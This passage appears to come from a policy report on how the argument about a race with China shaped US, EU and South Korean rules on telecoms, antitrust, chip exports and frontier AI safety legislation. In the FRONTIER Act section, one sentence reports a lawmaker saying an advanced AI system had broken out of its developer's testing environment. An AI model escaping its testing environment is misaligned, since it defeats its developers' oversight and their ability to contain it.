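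In September 2018 the FCC limited cities' fees for small cells to roughly the cities' own costs and restricted their rules on appearance. The FCC (2018) also set new deadlines for decisions on small cells, 60 days for an existing structure and 90 for a new one. A companion order barred cities from pausing approvals. The FCC presented the September order as part of winning "the global race to 5G" in its announcement, which Telecompetitor published as *FCC Adopts Rules for Next-Generation Wireless Infrastructure Deployment* (2018). An analysis in the National Law Review called the order a big win for the wireless industry at the expense of local authority over land use.

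The FCC's case depended on two predictions: that lower fees would lead companies to build more, and that building more would win the race. The first had some support, since the journalist David Shepardson reported that AT&T said Portland's fees were keeping it from installing small cells there. But a company that would have built anyway just keeps the savings. Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed the order, pointed out that no carrier had told Wall Street it would invest more in rural areas because of it. Community Networks' *FCC Stomps on Local Control in Latest Small Cell Decision*, which quotes her, puts the new fees at $100 per application and $270 a year per small cell, and calls them a public subsidy to the carriers.

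Dozens of cities sued, but in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of the FCC's rules. The one exception, according to Browne, Galloway and Seiver's *Ninth Circuit Upholds FCC's 2018 Small Cell, Local Moratoria, and One-Touch Make-Ready* (2020), was part of the limits on local rules about appearance. Cal Cities' *Court Restores Local Discretion Over Design Standards Involving Small Cell Wireless Facilities* (2020) called that "an important victory for cities," but the fee limits and deadlines, which the court upheld, mattered more to the companies' costs. Judge Bress would have sent the fee limits back to the FCC. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he thought the agency had not adequately explained why a fee above cost amounts to prohibiting service, which the statute forbids.

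The court had to decide whether the FCC had the legal power to issue the order and had given good enough reasons for it, not whether cheaper permits would beat China. China has since built millions of 5G base stations, far more than the United States, so by the most obvious measure they did not. China's carriers belong to the state and build when told to, and lower pole rents in cities like Portland could not have matched that. The order may still have brought some antennas sooner. Testing this would require comparing cities whose fees it cut with similar cities whose fees were already low.

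The FCC's limits on cities, adopted to win the race to 5G, remain in force although few politicians still talk about that race.

### Twelve former officials and the antitrust bills

By April 2018, Facebook had prepared a version of the argument to use against proposals to break it up. That month a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar point in public a year later. She said Americans worried about the power of technology companies should remember that China's "are not going to be broken up."

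In 2021 members of Congress introduced several bills to limit the largest platforms. According to the AI Now Institute, the industry responded by arguing that the bills would endanger national security. CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, warned in a paper that American companies might have to share data with foreign firms, and that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then made much the same case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that technology companies funded or were otherwise linked to.

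None of the bills became law, so nobody knows whether they would have helped China. But the premise behind the warning was already doubtful. In April 2021, five months before the letter, Chinese regulators had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Some analysts thought the state was bringing a powerful company into line rather than protecting competition, but the fine penalized Alibaba whatever the motive. The Biden administration also disputed the economics, stating in its July 2021 order on competition that the best answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

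The signers' ties are a good reason to give their letter less weight as expert opinion, since a legislator would naturally have assumed that twelve former officials were independent. But the ties don't make the point about mergers wrong. If a law bound American companies and not their foreign competitors, that would be a drawback no matter who pointed it out.

### How the argument came to AI

Much of the history of the AI version comes from a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, which Liu summarized for Transformer. The four take a side in the debate. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction," and Rendall and colleagues quote his view that American actors have constructed and promoted it almost entirely by themselves.

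Hashim and Liu also have funding links to Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that works on global catastrophic risks. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also paid for work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls. So it has supported both critics of the race story and people who acted on it. Liu discloses all this. The study is more reliable on who said what, which readers can mostly check, than on why they said it.

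American fears of losing to China grew quickly after the State Council released its plan for AI in 2017. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described the contest as at least as important as the space race. Also in 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

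Zuckerberg brought the argument into the debate over regulation in 2018, when he warned the Senate about facial recognition and Chinese competitors. He was testifying after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to try to win over the Chinese government.

Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military and wanted contracts, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In that period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

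Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more public money for research, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed, Schmidt started a private organization with the same aims and the same director. A later report by the AI Now Institute describes the general pattern as a move from deregulation to industrial policy, with companies asking the government for support as well as freedom from rules.

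In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, used the argument against AI safety regulation in the essay that ranked Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. In Senate hearings that year and the next, witnesses and senators often assumed that American companies were building technology that carried American values, a belief that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) calls "AI nationalism." One speaker warned the senators not to adopt the kind of regulation that China has. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules would put American companies at a disadvantage because Chinese companies have none.

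The argument had supporters in both parties by early 2025. The day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* saying "America Must Win the AI War." After DeepSeek released R1 that month, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

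In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it up in every proposal, including those on building data centers, getting agencies to buy AI, and letting developers train on copyrighted text. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Google used milder language in its submission, but it also described a "global AI competition" and said policy would decide the outcome.

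Some of these proposals have more to do with China than others. Chinese companies have lower costs if they can train on copyrighted books without paying and American companies can't. It is less clear how a government office buying an AI subscription would put China at a disadvantage.

### Election money

Technology companies have also used the argument in advertising and elections. The 2024 website against California's SB 1047 was one example. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its chief executive has said that differing state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead."

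In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections to back candidates who favor the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta started two super PACs of its own for the same elections, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

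Those sums indicate how much the companies care about AI policy, but not how much of the money went into messages about China or whether such messages changed any votes.

### The same race and opposite policies on chips

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. History partly supports her claim. People have cited competition with China to argue for larger defense budgets and weaker privacy law, and both for and against trade restrictions.

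The clearest split is over selling chips to China. Anthropic wants tight export controls. Its *2028* (May 2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale and could alter the balance of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out the strategy in 2024, proposing that a group of allied countries advance quickly while keeping the key chips from their rivals. Anthropic also favors some regulation at home, and endorsed California's SB 53.

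Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls on them "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." David Sacks agreed while advising the White House. He would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. Both also favor light AI regulation in the United States.

| | What winning means | Selling chips to China | Rules at home |
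|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Reaching human-level AI before China | Restrict | Some safety requirements |
| Anthropic | Keeping the most powerful AI out of authoritarian hands | Restrict | Some |
| David Sacks | A world that runs on American technology | Allow | Light |
| Nvidia | American chips in use everywhere | Allow | Light |

This dispute does not follow party lines. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the Trump administration angered national security experts who otherwise shared its aim of beating China when it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for China under the export rules. At a House hearing in April 2026, Dmitry Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, asked for strict enforcement of the chip controls so that the United States would not "arm the enemy," according to Rosen's *Our AI Race with China*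 (2026).

All four accept that the United States is competing with China and should win. Their first disagreement is over what winning means. If the goal is to build superintelligence first, selling chips to China is reckless, because chips are what China lacks. But each sale helps the United States a little if the goal is for customers around the world to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction," and anyone who agrees has much less reason to keep chips from China.

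They also disagree about what the controls do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. It also describes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, models that need less computing power, and better software. Supporters of the controls can cite the first finding, and Nvidia can cite the second. Both can be true, since a company can become more efficient under a shortage and still be worse off than it would be with more chips.

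Export controls also regulate American companies, and can be expensive for them. When Washington began requiring licenses for the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. Many supporters of the controls thus accept a heavy burden on an American company for the sake of the race, while opponents of a testing law say the race makes even a light burden too much. The contest premise can't settle which of them is right. On safety rules, Anthropic and Sacks disagree about the cost premise (how much a rule slows developers) and the priority premise (how much harm it prevents). Better estimates of how close China is would do little to resolve that disagreement.

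Sacks's definition of winning also creates a problem for the race argument. If the prize is market share, someone can coherently want both chip sales abroad and light rules at home. But losing market share is much less bad than living under a hostile superintelligence. In the inequality from the start of this report, *p* × *V* > *H*, the loss *V* is then some fraction of an industry's sales and a good deal of diplomatic influence. A loss of that size might justify rejecting a clumsy law with few benefits, but it hardly justifies rejecting one that makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. Someone who defends chip sales by saying that AI is an ordinary commercial technology shouldn't then oppose safety rules by saying that the future of freedom depends on being first.

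If a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Anthropic thinks, the company also has to show that the rules it supports cause almost no delay. That is easy for disclosure laws like SB 53 but would be much harder for a law with long mandatory waits, where Anthropic would have to argue that the harm prevented was worth the months lost.

### Motives

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, so a shortage of chips in China helps it, and safety rules are cheaper for a company that already does most of what they require. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking a recent warning from Anthropic seriously, without using it as a pretext to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's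 survival was at stake, later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers and now manages over $1.5 billion.

These interests don't show that any of them is wrong. Aschenbrenner may have invested that way because he believed his own essay. Nvidia and Anthropic recommend opposite policies on chips, and each stands to gain from its own recommendation, so we can't use self-interest to decide which of them to believe. Liu grants that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns."

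A speaker's motive matters more when the public can't check the claim. Anyone can check whether SB 53 requires approval before release, but only a company's own staff know how many weeks a test would add to their schedule. A company that wants to avoid the test shouldn't be the only source for that number. Ordinary listeners also had no way to verify Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project, and he was asking for billions of dollars.

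Private statements are better evidence of sincerity than public ones, and Biden's senior officials were, if anything, blunter in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with these officials came back to China and that "nothing else matters." By contrast, McNamara's committee mostly doubted the Concorde threat that the FAA was using to justify continuing its program. The Biden officials meant what they said, but their estimate of China's intentions could still be wrong.

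The same source also quotes a critic who argues that the real race to AGI is among companies, nearly all of them American. China's narrow gap with the US in 2026 makes that less true than it was, but competition among American companies still helps explain the lobbying. A company that worries mainly about its American competitors wants to move fast whatever China does. A rule that slowed every American company equally would do it little harm, so it should object mainly to rules that fall on it alone.

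## How the argument is turned into law

Since 2024, opponents of AI rules have cited competition as a reason to veto a safety bill, to override state laws and to postpone rules that had already passed. The US Congress has so far refused to override the states, so the White House has relied on lawsuits and conditions on grants. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act, but not the part that covers frontier models.

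### California's veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

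The campaign website funded by Andreessen's firm claimed that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI made a milder argument, telling the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that rules on frontier models should be federal because they affect national security and America's lead. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

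The warning about China was overstated. The bill would not have required developers to get official approval before releasing a model, and the leading developers had already promised to test their models for severe risks. It also applied to anyone offering a covered model in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving to Texas. Opponents had a better argument about liability. A developer that might have to pay for a catastrophe will probably test for longer, and a Chinese developer that sells only in China would not face that pressure.

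Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill's main fault was its focus on the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting.

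Newsom's veto message does not mention China or any other foreign rival. The only race it mentions is the one to "regulate a technology still in its infancy." Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement," but that concern would apply even if no other country were developing AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the veto came while Silicon Valley "competes in the global AI race", but that phrase was the broadcaster's own.

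Newsom also rejected delay, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and might well have to act alone if Congress did not. His official reasons for the veto do not depend on the race argument, though the campaign about China may still have influenced him, since a governor need not list every reason for a veto. Two weeks before the veto, he said publicly that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, especially on developers who publish their models.

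Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Its main requirement is a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for catastrophes. The veto therefore delayed California's frontier AI rules by about a year and made them considerably weaker.

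### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

Supporters said that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies while China caught up. They also compared the clause to the 1998 ban on internet taxes. The clause's main champion in the Senate was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had held a hearing that month titled "Winning the AI Race".

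The clause was part of a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes. But budget bills may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, so a state would have to suspend its AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz in late June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and faces. The exemption applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this condition undid most of the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and moved to strike the whole clause. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North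 Carolina voting to keep it.

That margin overstates the opposition. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, supporters no longer had the votes, and even Cruz voted to remove the clause. The vote does show that the Senate would not accept this version, which offered no federal laws and would have replaced state laws with what the legal scholar Charlie Bullock calls "essentially nothing" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

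### Why conservative states and child-safety groups resisted

Forty attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the ban in May 2025. In June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. These governors mostly shared the president's wish to beat China, but they did not want to lose the AI laws their states had passed. Tennessee, where Nashville has a large music industry, had protected musicians against AI copies of their voices. Many conservatives also believed on principle that states should govern themselves, and after years of disputes over what social media companies remove, they did not trust the same industry to regulate itself.

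Child-safety groups had a more specific grievance, because they had already tried waiting for Congress. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. That year a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, killed himself. States could respond to cases like that within a single legislative session. To these groups, the promise of future federal rules on AI sounded like the one they had heard about social media.

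The race argument is also weakest against child-safety rules. No one has explained how China would benefit from a rule that stops chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and such a rule costs developers little.

Later proposals were supposed to leave child-safety laws in place, but such an exemption is hard to write into law. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, for example, regulates the companies that operate chatbots. As Bullock points out, an operator may have to change how the model is trained in order to comply. A federal law that bars states from regulating training could therefore preempt the Idaho law, even though Idaho's legislators never meant to regulate training.

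In September 2026, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, joined AI safety and consumer groups in a letter to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the groups ask for a federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed (ARI (2026)). They argue that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

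There is also a practical case for letting states go first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls them "laboratories of democracy" that are trying different approaches to AI. Colorado, for example, replaced its broad 2024 act with one that was easier on businesses. If Congress had passed the original act, it would have applied nationwide, and Congress would probably have taken longer to fix it. The drawback is that companies have to keep up with each state's rules.

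### The Action Plan and the defense bill

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which tried to discourage state AI laws by limiting federal funding. It told the federal budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding grants, and limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also asked the FCC to look into whether state AI laws interfered with its work, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review past investigations that might burden AI companies.

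The plan did not specify which state laws were too burdensome, and as a set of instructions to federal agencies, it could not repeal any of them. Other parts of the plan gave more weight to safety, directing CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and calling for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them. The White House was thus willing to study dangerous capabilities but did not want states to regulate them.

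Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defense bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle on their own. Trump asked for a single federal standard in that bill or a separate one, and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The leaders could not find enough votes and left preemption out.

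### What an executive order can do to a state law

Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025, about a week after the defense bill attempt collapsed. The order gives a national standard as its goal and winning the race as its reason. It has four main tools, each with a serious limit:

- *Lawsuits.* The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for burdening commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A law does not become unconstitutional just because companies elsewhere have to change how they make their product.
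- *Money.* States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose access to whatever remained of a $42 billion broadband program after the networks had been paid for. Agencies were also to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. But Congress controls federal spending, and a state can sue an agency that adds conditions Congress never approved.
- *Federal agencies.* The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The FTC was to explain when a state law that makes AI systems alter truthful answers amounts to forcing companies to deceive people. The FCC's powers concern communications networks, however, and probably do not stretch to how a company trains a model. An FTC policy statement does not bind the courts.
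- *A bill.* Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress. It was not to override state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI, and it was to leave most state rules on data centers alone.

The order did not suspend any state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and by June 2026 Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill too, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, since a poor state with a large broadband grant has more to lose from a dispute with the federal government than California does.

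In March 2026, the White House set out a framework for Congress that would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure but could not regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

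When the race argument rests on the federal government's responsibility for foreign policy, it does not need the premise that state rules slow anyone down. But this version supports only a transfer of responsibility from the states to the federal government. If frontier AI is too important to national security for California to regulate, that is a reason for the federal government to regulate it.

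### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed such a transfer. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had favored stricter oversight of AI, and said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

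*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes requirements for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether they followed the plan and whether it was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could seek court orders against violators.

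In exchange, no state or city could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI.

The sponsors' competitive reason was fairly mild. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the US "shouldn't cede that ground." They did not name China, but their draft would have the United States form coalitions on technical standards and exclude China unless the US trade representative certified that it was following world trade rules.

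The audits and reports would add very little delay. A developer could publish its safety report on the day it released the model, and would not need a regulator's permission. Anyone who opposes the draft because of the race with China therefore has to explain how an audit of a company's procedures would delay a release by months.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labor groups. The White House was skeptical of any approach with strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes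 three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Bullock, who works on AI risk, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thinks Congress should reject it as written. His case for federal rules is strong. California's SB 53 lets a company comply by producing a vague document, and he gives xAI, Musk's AI company, as an example. The federal Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents. In Illinois, companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, while CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's license. But the draft doesn't clearly say what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

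His objection is that the draft takes more from the states than it gives back. Courts would have to decide which laws "specifically regulate" development, and he expects them to look at a law's effect rather than its label. He cites a Supreme Court case that, like the 2023 one, concerned a California law on pigs. The state had required slaughterhouses to put down animals that could not walk and banned the sale of their meat. A federal statute already barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as such a rule. California won the 2023 case, where no such statute applied. The two cases show how much stronger an act of Congress is than an executive order.

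On that reading, the draft would override much more than the three state laws on frontier safety:

| State law | What it does | What the federal draft offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois frontier law | Safety plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Similar duties, with licensed auditors and federal standards |
| California AB 2013 | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | A pilot project to design a documentation template |
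| Texas TRAIGA | Bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things | No matching rule on development |
| Chatbot laws such as Idaho's (might be overridden) | Protect children who talk to chatbots | No matching rule |

Trahan's office accepted that AB 2013 would be preempted, according to Roll Call. The Texas entry is the most awkward for the sponsors because, although producing such material is already a federal crime, Texas also lets its attorney general act against a company for building the tool.

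Bullock worries even more about the draft's effect on laws that states have not yet passed. If it became law, states could not respond to new dangers from AI development in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Congress would have to respond instead, and it has found AI laws much harder to pass than the states have.

### A narrower bill in July

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of this criticism on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." States could not impose their own duties on developers for audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep laws that protect minors, laws on how businesses use AI, and general laws, even where these are stricter than federal law. AB 2013 and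 the Texas law would therefore have a much better chance of surviving.

The new bill would preempt less state law than the June draft, but the summary mentions no expiry date, so the preemption might be permanent.

The FRONTIER Act also changes who is covered. The June draft based coverage on revenue alone, so a company could spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and avoid most duties because it had few customers. The Act's heavier duties would apply to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would need continuous outside assessment.

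Its strongest power, which is new, would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on fresh evidence. Together they come to about four and a half months, roughly the low estimate of the American lead over China. But an order would stop only one developer, and its American competitors could carry on. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and the company could then go to court. That is better protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to the company's models.

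The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used the race argument to promote it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that both are necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported the bill as "not perfect" but able to pass, and neither he nor Houchin described safety rules as helping China.

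### Congress after the midterms

Senators from both parties were also preparing an AI safety bill by September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but warned that regulation might not come quickly. On November 19, after the midterm elections, three House members from both parties published an outline for another, "sweeping" safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

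Congress had enacted none of these plans by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in force. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats did well in the midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

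Congress is now mostly debating whether a federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, a state can require stricter audits, and companies have to follow its rules as well as the federal ones. Under a ceiling, companies have a single set of rules, but everyone depends on Congress to update them. The FRONTIER Act is a ceiling on three subjects and leaves most others to the states. Few people still openly defend a moratorium with no federal rules.

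### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union chose to delay its own law. The AI Act's longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to run a medical device. Their makers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone these duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates the following May:

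| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Supporters gave two reasons that are easy to confuse. One, which has nothing to do with China or the United States, was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its duties in general terms, and Europe's standards bodies were supposed to turn them into instructions that an engineer can follow. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards were due in 2025 but slipped into 2026 or later, and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what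 compliance meant, and that kind of uncertainty holds back investment.

The other reason was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in technology partly because of its regulations, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

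The Commission's original design fitted the first reason well. The duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them. That is sensible, but it means the duties will not start until December 2027 even if the standards are finished long before.

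Delaying the AI Act will not do much to help European companies catch up with foreign competitors, because the delay helps both. The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a Californian company that offers hiring software in Paris gets the same delay as a French one. European companies do benefit somewhat more, because they make a larger share of their sales in the EU, and European businesses that use AI may get new products sooner.

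The Omnibus delay does even less for Europe's position at the frontier, because it applies to systems such as software that sorts job applications, not to the general-purpose models that a race to superintelligence would involve. The Act's duties for those models, including extra safety duties for the most powerful ones, began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider Digital Omnibus, which also proposed changes to privacy law, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The AI delay most affects people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan before December 2027. European privacy and discrimination law still gives them some protection, but they will often find it harder to learn what went wrong.

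### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, aiming to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The law took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" systems such as those used in health care or hiring, and take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

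The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. The fines are small anyway, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Start-ups had complained that the law was too vague to follow, while civil society groups thought it protected people too little.

South Korea is trying to catch up with the United States and China, so it can't argue that it needs to protect a lead. The public also gives up less under its solution than under a moratorium, because companies already have to follow the law. Officials can see where the law causes trouble before they start punishing anyone. However, a company willing to ignore the law faces little penalty.

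### What each measure leaves in place

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Rules left in place | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Final | None on frontier safety until SB 53 | Legislature passes a new bill |
| 2025 moratorium | Removed by the Senate | General laws only | Would have expired after ten years |
| December 2025 order | In force | All state laws, unless a court blocks one | Any president can revoke it |
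| Great American AI Act | Draft | Federal duties for frontier developers, gaps elsewhere | Preemption expires after three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Federal duties, and most other state laws | Congress has to change it |
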